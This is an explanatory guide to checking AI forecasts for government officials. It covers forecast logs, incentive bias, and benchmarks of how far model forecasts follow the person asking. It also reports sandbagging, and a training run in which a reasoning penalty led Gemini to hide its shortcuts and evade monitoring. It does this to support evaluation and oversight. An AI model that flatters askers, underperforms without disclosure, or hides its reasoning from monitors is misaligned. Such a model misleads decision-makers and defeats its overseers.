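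An AI forecaster's track record can go out of date faster than a person's. A person's forecasting skill changes slowly, but a supplier can replace a model without changing the product's name. Even changing a setting can have a large effect. In the spring 2026 contest, two of Metaculus's bots used GPT-5.1 with the same prompt and news source. The one set to reason for longer averaged 11.3 points against the other in-house bots, compared with 4.6 for the one set to reason for less time. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at the higher setting, so an upgrade may not improve forecasts, though the margins of error overlap.

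Prompts can fail in the same way. Metaculus once tuned a prompt by rewarding agreement with the site's crowd forecast, and the tuned bot did worse in live competition than the original (2.76 points per question against 4.71). Replacing one search provider with another has made little measurable difference, but removing search altogether made the Brier score 3.6 times as bad in the live test of the system built by Alur and colleagues.

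A model's track record can also worsen even when nobody changes the model, because its training data gets older. In one backtest in the same review, accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Access to current news reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

A track record applies to the whole system, including the model, its settings, the prompt and the search tool. A specialized forecaster's score does not carry over to a general chatbot that uses the same model. When a supplier announces a new version, an office can run the old and new versions on the same live questions until it has enough results to compare them. Questions that have already resolved are a poor substitute, since the new model may have learned the answers. If the supplier withdraws the old version immediately, the office should treat the replacement as promising but remember that its record is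 still short.

### Keeping a forecast log

A log can be a simple spreadsheet. The entry below uses the reservist question from the neighboring country, with invented results.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Question and settlement rule | Will the government call up at least 50,000 reservists between January 1 and March 31? A published decree settles it or, failing that, the defense ministry's analysts by April 30 |
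| Forecast and time | 80%, January 10, 9:00 a.m. |
| Estimator | Model version, reasoning setting, prompt, search tool, number of runs |
| Information supplied | Public news only; no market price |
| Rival forecasts | Base rate 25%; desk analyst 55%, recorded before seeing the machine's figure |
| Related questions | Numbers 112 to 131, on the same crisis |
| Action taken | Two brigades moved to the border on January 14 |
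| Outcome | Call-up on March 3; settled on March 5 |
| Squared error | Machine 0.04, analyst 0.2025, base rate 0.5625 |

The log needs both the date of the event and the date of settlement. A forecast made between the two is about something that has already happened, and should not count. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public record of forecasts from three AI companies, gives the date of the snapshot behind its comparisons and the later date on which someone checked each question's status. It also warns that the recorded settlement may come after the event.

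Staff should log every question they ask the AI system, including those that led to no action, or the log will end up containing mainly the successes people remember. When a forecast changes, they should add a new line and keep the old one. Someone other than whoever made the forecast should judge the outcome. If a question turns out to be too ambiguous to score, staff should keep it in the log and record why it wasn't scored. The office should compare forecasters only on questions that all of them answered, and report results separately by subject, forecast horizon and system version.

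The office also needs to store the raw probabilities and outcomes, because a published score can change even when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters' index on ForecastBench's market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, although they had made no new forecasts. Their lead over the market price did not change, but the pool of questions used to scale the index had become harder.

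The minister can see a line from the log beside the next 80% forecast, such as "On 60 earlier questions about troop movements within 90 days, this version gave 75% to 85%, and 44 of the events happened." That is a frequency of 73%, with a margin of error from roughly 60% to 85%. The record is consistent with the forecast of 80%, but also with 70%, so a minister who would mobilize at 75% can't decide from the record alone.

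## Checking incentives: careers for people, training for machines

A good track record is a weaker guide when somebody powerful wants a particular answer. A minister has no stake in most of the questions in a forecast log. But when the question is whether a neighboring country will mobilize, the minister may have promised voters peace or asked parliament for a larger army. A forecaster who knows this has a reason to move the estimate toward the answer the minister wants.

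### Why subordinates shade their forecasts

Pleasing a superior is the most familiar motive. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, recalls working as a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005, when a general sat down at Curlee's laptop and deleted a graph showing that attacks were rising. The general had a call with the president within the hour. Curlee printed the document without the graph.

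Analysts who fear blame usually err toward warning, because people remember the analyst who missed a war longer than the one who raised a false alarm. Orders can have the same effect, as when Moscow required its officers in London to report alarming signs. An armed service also has a financial motive to report a larger threat, since it can then ask for more troops. But a commander who expects to repair 100 tanks may promise 80, because beating a low target looks better than missing an honest one. Because these motives bias forecasts in different directions, a minister can't tell which way to correct a forecast just from knowing that the adviser has a stake in it.

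### What an interested adviser can credibly say

Even a minister who knows the direction and size of an adviser's bias loses much of the adviser's information. Suppose a general knows how serious a threat is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the minister considers every value equally likely. The minister wants the response to match the threat. The general, whose service would gain from a bigger response, wants it to exceed the threat by 0.1. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual response and the one they want. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) worked out what an adviser can credibly say in this kind of situation, and the version used here comes from Columbia University lecture notes.

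Only vague reports from the general can be credible. If the minister believed exact reports, a general who saw a threat of 0.5 would report 0.6. If the minister subtracted 0.1 from every report to correct for this, the general would report 0.7, and so on.

Suppose the general says "low" for threats below 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The minister's best response is the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A general who sees a threat of exactly 0.3 wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message is equally good. The general does better with "low" below 0.3 and with "high" above it, so telling the truth is in the general's own interest.

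This would not work with three messages. The general is indifferent at a boundary only if the range above it is wider than the range below it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Two ranges with widths of 0.3 and 0.7 meet this condition and fill the scale exactly. Three ranges would need widths of at least 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the scale's length of 1. A bias of 0.05 would leave room for three messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, nothing the general says is credible.

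The general would also benefit from being able to commit to complete honesty. With two messages, the minister's average loss is about 0.031, against 0.083 with no advice, and the general's is about 0.041. With that commitment, the minister would lose nothing and the general only 0.01. The minister would do better with an adviser who had no stake and a typical error of 0.15 (an average loss of 0.0225) than with this perfectly informed general. In practice, a minister who hears "0.62" from an adviser with a known stake should take it to mean only "high".

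### Paying for honest forecasts

Talk costs the general nothing in this model, and nobody checks it afterward. When someone can observe the result, a bonus can make honesty pay. In 1976 the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed a scheme of this kind, which Soviet planners had introduced for factories. The manager forecasts an output *F*, the factory produces *A*, and the bonus is

*bF* + *a*(*A* − *F*) if output reaches the forecast, and

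*bF* − *c*(*F* − *A*) if it falls short,

where *a* is smaller than *b* and *b* is smaller than *c*. Take the tank-repair commander, with coefficients of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, who knows that the depot will finish 100 tanks. Forecasting 80 pays 24 plus 4 for the 20 extra tanks, or 28. Forecasting 100 pays 30. Forecasting 120 pays 36 minus 10 for the shortfall, or 26. The honest forecast pays best.

A real commander is uncertain about output. Raising the forecast by one tank gains the commander 0.1 if output turns out higher and loses 0.2 if it turns out lower, so raising it is worthwhile as long as the chance of a shortfall is below one third. The commander will therefore name the 33rd percentile, the figure that output has a one-in-three chance of falling below. In general, the percentile is (*b* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*). A minister who mistakes the commander's figure for the median will expect too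 few tanks, and could get the median by raising *b* to 0.35.

The scheme fails if this year's forecast becomes next year's quota, because the commander then has a reason to forecast low again. It also pays more when output is higher, which suits a repair depot but not an intelligence office that forecasts attacks, which should not earn more when there are more attacks.

The usual tool for forecasts of events is a proper scoring rule. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is proper, but the average unsquared gap is not. The table shows the expected penalty for an analyst who believes the chance of a call-up is 70%.

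| Forecast the analyst reports | Expected squared gap | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | **0.21** | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | **0.30** |

Under the plain gap, the analyst does best by claiming certainty. Squaring makes a large miss cost so much that exaggeration no longer pays.

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts only if the analyst cares about the score. If superiors treat errors about wars that happen as ten times worse than errors about wars that don't, an analyst who believes the chance of war is 20% will minimize the weighted penalty by reporting 71%. Career incentives can therefore undo a scoring rule even when no one asks for a dishonest forecast.

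### Accountability, dissent and outside review

Few offices pay analysts by their forecasting scores, so most rely on supervision. Supervisors who judge analysts by single outcomes punish bad luck. Judging their reasoning avoids this, but analysts can follow every procedure and still forecast badly. In a 2017 paper, Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues compared the two approaches in a ten-month tournament with more than a thousand forecasters. Those held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, but the second group shared knowledge that was more useful to others. The tournament scored many questions, so luck mattered less than it does when a superior judges an analyst by one failure.

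Protection for dissent is meant for cases where the pressure comes from a superior. According to Curlee, who later briefed the vice president and worked at the White House, the US rules provide dissent channels, footnotes for alternative views, and an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias. Curlee considers the ombudsman weak because the office reports up the same chain of command that may be applying the pressure.

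A case from 2025 shows the limits of these protections. The White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government had directed the criminal gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. The council concluded that it had not, which undercut the administration's legal case for using a 1798 wartime law. Curlee, who relayed the request, reports that the chief of staff to then-Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard pressed the council's acting chair to "rethink" the finding. The chair refused, and Gabbard removed him.

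Most evidence on how common such pressure is comes from surveys of the people who feel it. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic about a survey in which the number of CIA employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since President Trump returned to office. The survey was voluntary, its results are unpublished, and it is unclear how many people replied. Al Jazeera's summary of the same report adds that most respondents were satisfied with their own managers. The problem predates this administration. In a 2015 survey at US Central Command, cited by The Intercept (2024), over 65% of respondents believed that someone had suppressed or distorted their analysis, though that figure includes editorial disagreements, which can be legitimate.

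Outside reviewers can be independent of the office whose work they check, but they can have a stake of their own. On February 20, 2026, the CIA (2026) announced that its director, John Ratcliffe, had ordered the retraction or substantive revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had selected them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, and an internal review under the deputy director also found that they fell short of the agency's standards. The agency released redacted versions of three, which dealt with women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic. One dates from the Obama administration, one from Trump's first term and one from the Biden administration (Lyngaas, 2026, *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet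 standards*).

Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the decision and complained that reports of this kind "contain no intelligence." A senior CIA official justified the decision by saying that the topics were inappropriate for the agency and that some of the reports relied on biased sources, according to The Independent's *Trump’s CIA pulls 19 intelligence reports, including analyses of white nationalism*.

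Critics see the retractions themselves as political. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* reports that several former intelligence officials read the three reports and questioned the agency's grounds for retracting them. It warns that analysts may learn which conclusions are acceptable. Stabile (2026), in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*, argues that later events support the report on extremism, which described women taking on new roles in propaganda and recruitment. In 2025 a US court sentenced Dallas Humber, a leading propagandist and recruiter for the Terrorgram Collective, to 30 years in prison. Stabile also notes that the board includes Devin Nunes, a former congressman known for disputing intelligence on foreign interference in the 2016 election.

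The critics have the better case on the published evidence, though they can judge only three of the 19 products. A topic's suitability for the CIA is a question of priorities, and a report on an unsuitable topic can still be accurate. The public statement cites no false claim or failed forecast. By contrast, when the same board, under an earlier name, reviewed the 1984 estimates of Soviet fears, it set out the evidence that analysts had explained away. Curlee proposes that every retraction include a written rationale, go to the congressional committees and preserve dissents. Curlee also accepts that Ratcliffe's separate review of the 2016 election assessment found real problems, including a rushed timetable, so a reviewer with political motives may still be right about some faults.

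### What training rewards in a machine

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a career is training, in which developers adjust the model to give more answers of the kind they reward. Promotions, bonuses and the threat of losing a security clearance don't affect a model, and a reprimand typed into a chat usually has no effect once the conversation ends. To check a model's incentives, a decision-maker therefore has to ask what its developers rewarded.

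In training, models are often rewarded for the answers people choose when they compare several, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the person asking seems to want to hear. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) cites research that traces part of this tendency to preference data that favored agreement over correctness.

Another common reward is one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Developers use it for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this reward will make models overconfident. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the model earns the most points by always answering "yes", and it loses nothing by claiming to be certain. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) makes the same point and reports that adding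 a Brier score to the reward improves both accuracy and calibration.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such combined reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q*, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 50% chance of being right that honestly reports 50% earns 0.25 on average. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so trying is worthwhile. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the squared one, the honest attempt would earn about −0.19 and the deliberate error would still earn 0. The logarithmic score is also proper, but in this combination it would reward the model for being wrong on purpose.

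That problem doesn't arise when the forecast is the answer. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained an open OpenAI model on 7,076 questions about news events whose outcomes were already known. For each question, the model wrote eight forecasts using only articles published before a cutoff date. The training program scored them and made the model more likely to produce forecasts like those that scored better than the average of the eight. The team repeated the training with five different proper scores and tested each version on 965 new questions.

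Every trained version improved on the untrained model, whose Brier score of 0.186 was only a little better than the 0.204 it would have earned by giving the base rate every time. Training on the Brier score lowered that score to 0.165 and cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 11 percentage points to 5.7. Training on the logarithmic score reduced the gap to 4.3 points, but training on a score that responds mainly to differences near 50% left it at 9.5. In theory, all five scores give the best expected result for honest probabilities, but they differ in how strongly they correct each kind of error during limited training. Turtel and colleagues trained most versions only once, and when they repeated the training, small differences between the Brier and logarithmic versions changed.

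A supplier who trains on proper scores has therefore removed one cause of overconfidence. But the example questions in that study gave no sign of what the person asking hoped to hear, so the results don't show how the model would answer a minister who had already announced a view.

### How far forecasts follow the person asking

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *CheatBench*. They asked current models for the probability of seven developments, such as a crewed Mars landing by 2040. They asked each question both alone and after a line in which the user claimed to work in the field and either believed or doubted that the event would happen. Each model answered each version 100 times. The researchers then divided the change in the average answer by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model's average is 40% without the added line, it can rise by at most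 60 points toward a believer's view or fall by at most 40 points toward a skeptic's.

Two of Anthropic's models and one of Google's moved their forecasts 1–7% of the way to 100% for believers, but 22–34% of the way to 0% for skeptics. A forecast of 40% would rise to 41–44% for a believer and fall to 26–31% for a skeptic. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek moved about half the way in either direction, which would turn 40% into roughly 70% or 20%. If the Anthropic and Google models show the same pattern on warnings of war, they will falsely reassure a minister who doubts that war is coming more than they falsely alarm one who fears it. But Phan and colleagues chose these questions because earlier tests had shown movement on them, so typical shifts are probably smaller.

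Some of the movement may also be reasonable, since an expert's opinion is evidence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated evidence from flattery by asking each question with no opinion, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. If a model shifts more when the opinion comes from the user than when it comes from the third party, the content of the opinion can't explain the difference. The questions were about how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

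For GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a user's opinion shifted the odds by the equivalent of a move from 50% to 60%. Attributing the same opinion to a third party produced most of that shift, and attributing it to the user added the equivalent of about two points. In a much smaller model from Meta, the third party's opinion had no effect, but the user's opinion shifted the odds by the equivalent of a move from 50% to 76%. A test that compares only the question alone with the question plus the user's opinion would overstate sycophancy in GPT-4o mini, though mentioning a third party's view may itself hint at what the user thinks.

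Even mild sycophancy can mislead a careful person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who tells a chatbot a theory and receives examples chosen to fit it. It shows that the user becomes more confident but is no more likely to have found the truth. Suppose a minister thinks war is 60% likely and the system agrees. If the minister believes the system is right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule raises the minister's estimate to about 86%. But if the system would have agreed with either view, the estimate should have stayed at 60%.

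Some biases don't depend on the asker. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models for the probability that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. A model that gives 70% to success and 40% to failure has an optimistic tilt of 10 points, because the two add up to 110%. Fourteen of the models were optimistic, by 4 to 17 points on average, and the other two, both from Anthropic, were pessimistic. The later stages of training, which turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, moved Meta's Llama models toward optimism and Alibaba's Qwen models away from it.

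Changing "a person" in the question to "you" or "your friend" moved the estimates by less than two points, so flattery probably doesn't explain the tilt. Warning one model about its optimism reduced that optimism by only about a third. The tilt disappeared when the question stated the base rate, but those models were only repeating the number they were given. This is still a reason to include the base rate when asking whether an operation will succeed, and to ask about failure as well.

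### Asking under different hopes

These experiments suggest a check that could replace asking what a subordinate stands to gain. The minister's staff can give the system the same question and evidence many times, changing only who the asker is or what the asker seems to want, and measure how much the answer changes. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) similarly compares prompts that differ in exactly one attribute of a person. As with the consistency checks, each run needs a fresh conversation, so the check suits a machine better than a human analyst.

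The table gives invented results for the question about reservists.

| Line added before the question | Average forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| "A colleague expects no call-up." | 36% |
| "I expect no call-up." | 31% |
| "I hope there is no call-up, because we have just cut the army." | 34% |
| "I hope there is a call-up, because it would justify our new brigades." | 45% |

The four-point drop to 36% is hard to judge because the colleague's view might deserve some weight. The further drop to 31% comes from who holds the opinion. The last two lines give the clearest test, because an asker's hopes give almost no evidence about the neighbor's plans. If a system forecasts 34% for one hope and 45% for the other, its forecast has shifted by 11 points for no good reason.

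Random variation can produce shifts too. If single answers typically vary by 8 points around their average, 30 runs of each version give a margin of error of about 4 points for the difference between the two averages, and 100 runs of each reduce it to about 2. Staff should test hopes in both directions, since Phan and colleagues' forecasts often moved more in one direction than the other. Staff can also vary the asker's rank or apparent expertise. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested older Anthropic models on factual questions and found that people who seemed credulous often got less accurate answers than people who seemed skeptical.

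The written assessment needs the same comparison as the number. *Reporting Under Pressure* scores changes in factual claims separately from changes in tone, because a system can make bad news sound better without changing the facts. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) raises the worry that a model asked for policy proposals may leave out caveats about cause and effect. If a junior analyst gets those caveats but the minister doesn't, the minister is getting a worse assessment.

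If the answer changes with what the asker seems to want, the simplest remedy is to keep the asker's wishes out of the question. Someone other than the minister can submit it, using a fixed template that omits the minister's name, office and preferred policy. A system that searches the news can still find the minister's speeches. Asking the question twice, with opposite hopes stated, and averaging the answers is a poor substitute, because the two biases may differ in size and so not cancel out.

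A system can pass this check and still forecast badly. It might have the same bias whoever asks, or put little effort into the question. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. Only scores on resolved questions can show whether consistent forecasts are also accurate.

### Who answers for the forecast

Officials can put political pressure on an AI system's output without going through an analyst. Curlee distinguishes between direct orders to change a conclusion, subtler pressure through repeated questions, selective use of reports, and retaliation. With an AI system, an official can write a conclusion into the instructions, keep rewording a question, or switch to a supplier whose model gives more welcome answers. Selective use becomes especially easy. If one run in ten puts the chance of war below 30%, an official who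 runs the system 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one such forecast to put in the briefing. A log of every run would reveal this, provided the official can't edit it.

When a government fires an analyst for an unwelcome judgment, the analyst's colleagues learn to stay silent. Blaming a model for a bad forecast would achieve little, because the model goes on answering as before until its developers retrain or replace it. The people who chose the training reward, worded the question, tested the system and acted on the result can change what happens next.

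Each of them should therefore be identifiable. Curlee wants every declassified intelligence document to show at least its originating office and date, after the White House released a CIA note in July 2026 that had neither. A machine's forecast should also name an official who has read it and can refuse to send it on. In Baghdad in 2005, an analyst could have refused when the general said to print the document without its graph.

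## Checking the reasons and the sources

An official who signs a forecast should be able to defend it under questioning. Suppose an analyst tells the minister that the neighboring country is 80% likely to call up its reservists by March. A good superior first separates what the analyst knows from what the analyst infers. The analyst may know from satellite images that forty trains are standing at army depots, but only infer that they are there to collect reservists.

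The superior then looks for the assumption the conclusion most depends on. Here, that may be that the railway has no other use for forty trains in January. If a grain harvest could explain the trains, the 80% estimate has much less support. The superior also asks what would change the estimate. An answer like "I'd drop to 40% if the trains left empty" gives the minister something to watch for. An analyst who can't name anything may not have weighed the alternatives. The superior also asks who the sources are, because an informant in the transport ministry may know the timetable well but have heard only gossip about the cabinet's plans.

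### Structured techniques and how well they work

Intelligence services have turned such questions into set procedures called structured analytic techniques. In a key assumptions check, analysts list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold, then ask what could make each item false. In devil's advocacy, someone makes the best case against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe it.

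The CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised the most elaborate of the well-known techniques, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence, then build a matrix showing which evidence fits which explanation. They refine the matrix and look for the explanation with the least evidence against it, since most evidence fits several explanations. They check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items of evidence, report on all the explanations, and name future events that would change their minds. Heuer calls this a "proven process" in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*.

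Controlled tests have not supported that description. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave a probability task to analysts who had just trained in ACH and to others from the same cohort who had not. The ACH group's probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts worked far better, reducing the typical error by 61%.

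In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that, among fifty analysts in the experiment, those using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) were less likely to take account of base rates. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) made the task more realistic by varying how reliable the sources were, and ACH again gave no advantage.

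The matrix can mislead. Suppose such train movements have meant an exercise nine times in ten and a call-up once. Two new, independent pieces of evidence arrive, each twice as likely before a call-up as before an exercise. The odds of a call-up rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. But an analyst using the matrix might mark both items as evidence against an exercise and neither as evidence against a call-up, and so choose the less likely explanation. The matrix has no place to record that nine of the ten earlier movements were exercises. It also treats each item separately, even when two come from the same informant.

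These experiments used short tasks with known answers. They don't rule out using the matrix as an audit trail, which Heuer also recommended. Researchers have seldom tested key assumptions checks or devil's advocacy rigorously, so there is not yet enough evidence to prefer them.

In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, a paper from the research organization RAND, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose combining the techniques with forecasting. Analysts would use probabilities and carefully built questions inside established methods such as scenario planning and red-team analysis, in which a team takes the adversary's side. For the minister's trains, the key assumption could become a question with a date: "Will the railway load grain at any of the five depots before January 31?" The main benefit is that an office could score the answers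 and eventually learn whether its key assumptions tend to hold.

### Why questioning reveals less about a machine

Decision-makers can learn from how a human analyst answers, as well as from what the analyst says. Suppose half of an office's estimates rest on thin evidence, and analysts hesitate under questioning 60% of the time when their evidence is thin but only 20% of the time when it is strong. A decision-maker who sees an analyst hesitate should then raise the probability that the evidence is thin from 50% to 75%. If an AI system answers equally smoothly whether its evidence is thin or strong, the probability stays at 50%.

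Follow-up questions also help distinguish a human expert from a bluffer. Someone who has studied a neighboring country's railways for ten years can usually answer a fourth follow-up question, and a bluffer usually can't. This test is less useful for a language model, which can keep producing plausible answers through dozens of questions without having that expertise. A human analyst who says "I'm certain" and turns out to be wrong may also lose credibility, which is a reason to be careful with the claim. A model has no such reason, and it may change its answer merely because a minister sounds doubtful.

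The content of a machine's answer can still be useful. If the answer cites a railway timetable, the minister's staff can look it up, but they can't assume that the timetable influenced the 80% figure.

People also misreport their reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often can't tell what influenced their judgments and give a plausible explanation instead. An analyst's hesitations and track record give a superior some protection against this, but a fluent AI system offers only a track record.

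### Whether the stated reasons produced the forecast

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They can test this by putting a hint in the question and checking whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an April 2025 test by the AI company Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

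Those figures probably overstate the problem. Exame also reports on a July 2026 paper in which Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were rated as faithful by other measures. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews many such measures and cites work finding that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning, so no single percentage applies to every forecast.

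In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed one news article at a time from the evidence given to a small model built for forecasting, and averaged three new forecasts after each removal. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it did between repeated runs on the full evidence.

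Some of the 107 may be false alarms. If single forecasts vary by 8 points around their average, two averages of three runs will differ by more than 5 points 44% of the time even when nothing has changed. The measure of reasoning compares wording, so it could also miss a small edit that reverses the meaning.

The same team tried adding a misleading article. The model followed the article and openly cited it on 81% of 489 questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 12 questions. A source that appears in an explanation therefore probably influenced the forecast, but one that doesn't appear may have influenced it too.

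Sarfati and colleagues also made a larger version of the model answer immediately, with no written reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned first, and it gave the same answer on 67% of the questions in the main test. Reasoning first improved accuracy by about two points. Most of the text a minister would read as this model's grounds for a forecast was written after the forecast was largely fixed. Both models are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, which may rely more on their written reasoning, especially on hard problems. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of Google's latest safety report, notes that Google's model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that its performance on hard tasks then suffers.

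A forecast can come with tidy reasoning and still be unreliable. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested models that were told to ignore outcomes they already knew. Models trained to reason at length wrote the cleanest-looking explanations, but their forecasts differed most from those of models that really didn't know the outcomes. Readers can't check a forecast's reasoning step by step as they would in mathematics, because there is no single correct line of reasoning to compare it with.

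Training can make matters worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way of earning the training reward without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the training run. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number it did not mention roughly quadrupled.

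The run was small and wasn't used for any released model. But in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was the likely cause. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) had reported the same effect. An intelligence agency could make the same mistake without noticing. If it penalized a forecasting model for citing gossip, the model might stop citing gossip but keep using it. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier rewarded or penalized the model for what its reasoning contained.

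Having a second model read the first model's reasoning may not help. Exame reports a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model looked for violations in records of another's actions. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not disclose the number of records or explain the result, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped. But a plausible explanation apparently can lead a model to miss violations it would have caught from the actions alone.

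Another option is to examine the model's internal activity. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier on this activity, and its output tracked shifts in the forecast much more closely than the model's written reasoning did. An agency could try this if it runs the model on its own computers, but usually not if it rents access from a supplier.

### Changing the evidence and running the forecast again

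Anyone who can control what a model reads can test its reasons directly. ACH already tells analysts to imagine that a critical item of evidence is wrong. With a model, staff can actually take the item away. The check goes as follows:

1. Collect the documents behind the forecast in a fixed set and switch off web search, or the system may find the removed item again.
2. Run the forecast about 30 times on the full set, and record how important each document is in the explanations.
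3. Remove one document, change nothing else, and run the forecast another 30 times in fresh conversations.
4. Put the document back with its meaning reversed, and repeat.
5. Remove something irrelevant as a control, to see how much the forecast moves for no good reason.
6. Compare each change in the average forecast with the importance recorded in step 2.

The table shows invented results for the call-up. Differences of less than about 4 points could be due to chance, as in the tests that varied the asker's hopes.

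| Change to the evidence | Importance in the explanation | Average forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 80% | |
| Remove satellite images of trains at depots | Main reason | 78% | −2 |
| Reverse them, so that the depots are empty | Main reason | 75% | −5 |
| Remove an informant's report that the cabinet has approved a call-up | Minor support | 60% | −20 |
| Remove a news article about canceled army leave | None | 71% | −9 |
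| Remove a weather report (control) | None | 79% | −1 |

According to the explanation, the forecast was based on the satellite images, but the informant's report changed it ten times as much as the images did. The article on army leave also affected the forecast, but the explanation left it out. A minister who had read only the explanation would have asked for more satellite images, when it would have been more useful to ask how the informant knew.

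Staff can also check whether the informant's report should change the forecast that much. The odds of a call-up are 4 to 1 with the report and 1.5 to 1 without it, so the report multiplies the odds by about 2.7. That is right only if such a report is about 2.7 times as likely to appear when a call-up is coming as when it isn't. If the informant's handlers think 1.5 times is more realistic, the forecast should fall from 80% to 69%. A minister who would mobilize at 75% would then wait.

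The images might still matter more than they appear to in the table. If a rail-traffic report in the same set describes the same trains, removing either document alone has little effect because the model can still get the information from the other. If removing both lowers the forecast to 62%, the explanation was right about the trains. Staff should therefore remove overlapping documents together.

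If staff reverse a document, the new version may contradict the others so plainly that the model gives it little weight. In a set of twenty documents, about one will seem to matter by chance alone, so staff should repeat any surprising result. The six versions in the table need 180 runs, which would cost about $250 at last year's rate of $1.40 per question for leading contest bots.

### Tracing reports to their origin

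The check identifies the documents that changed the forecast, but someone still has to find out whether they are true. The first step is to open every citation, because a model may invent a source. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Misreadings are harder to catch because the document exists. If an article reports that parliament debated a call-up and the AI's summary says parliament approved one, only someone who reads the article will notice the error.

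The next step is to find out where each source got its information. Suppose the chance of a call-up is 20%, and three newspapers report that one is coming. If each report is three times as likely when a call-up is coming as when it isn't, and the papers reached their conclusions independently, the chance rises to 87%. If all three rely on the same unnamed official, they count as one report, and the chance rises only to 43%.

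Human analysts have treated reports from a single source as independent evidence, with serious results. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US military intelligence circulated almost 100 reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. An AI system that reads hundreds of articles in a few minutes will meet this problem more often, because news outlets constantly copy from one another. Staff can list the sources each report relies on, group the reports that share an origin, and rerun the forecast without the whole group.

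Even a true report from a named source can make a forecast less accurate. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news sometimes made their forecasts worse, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumors and to the newest information.

### Information that an adversary plants

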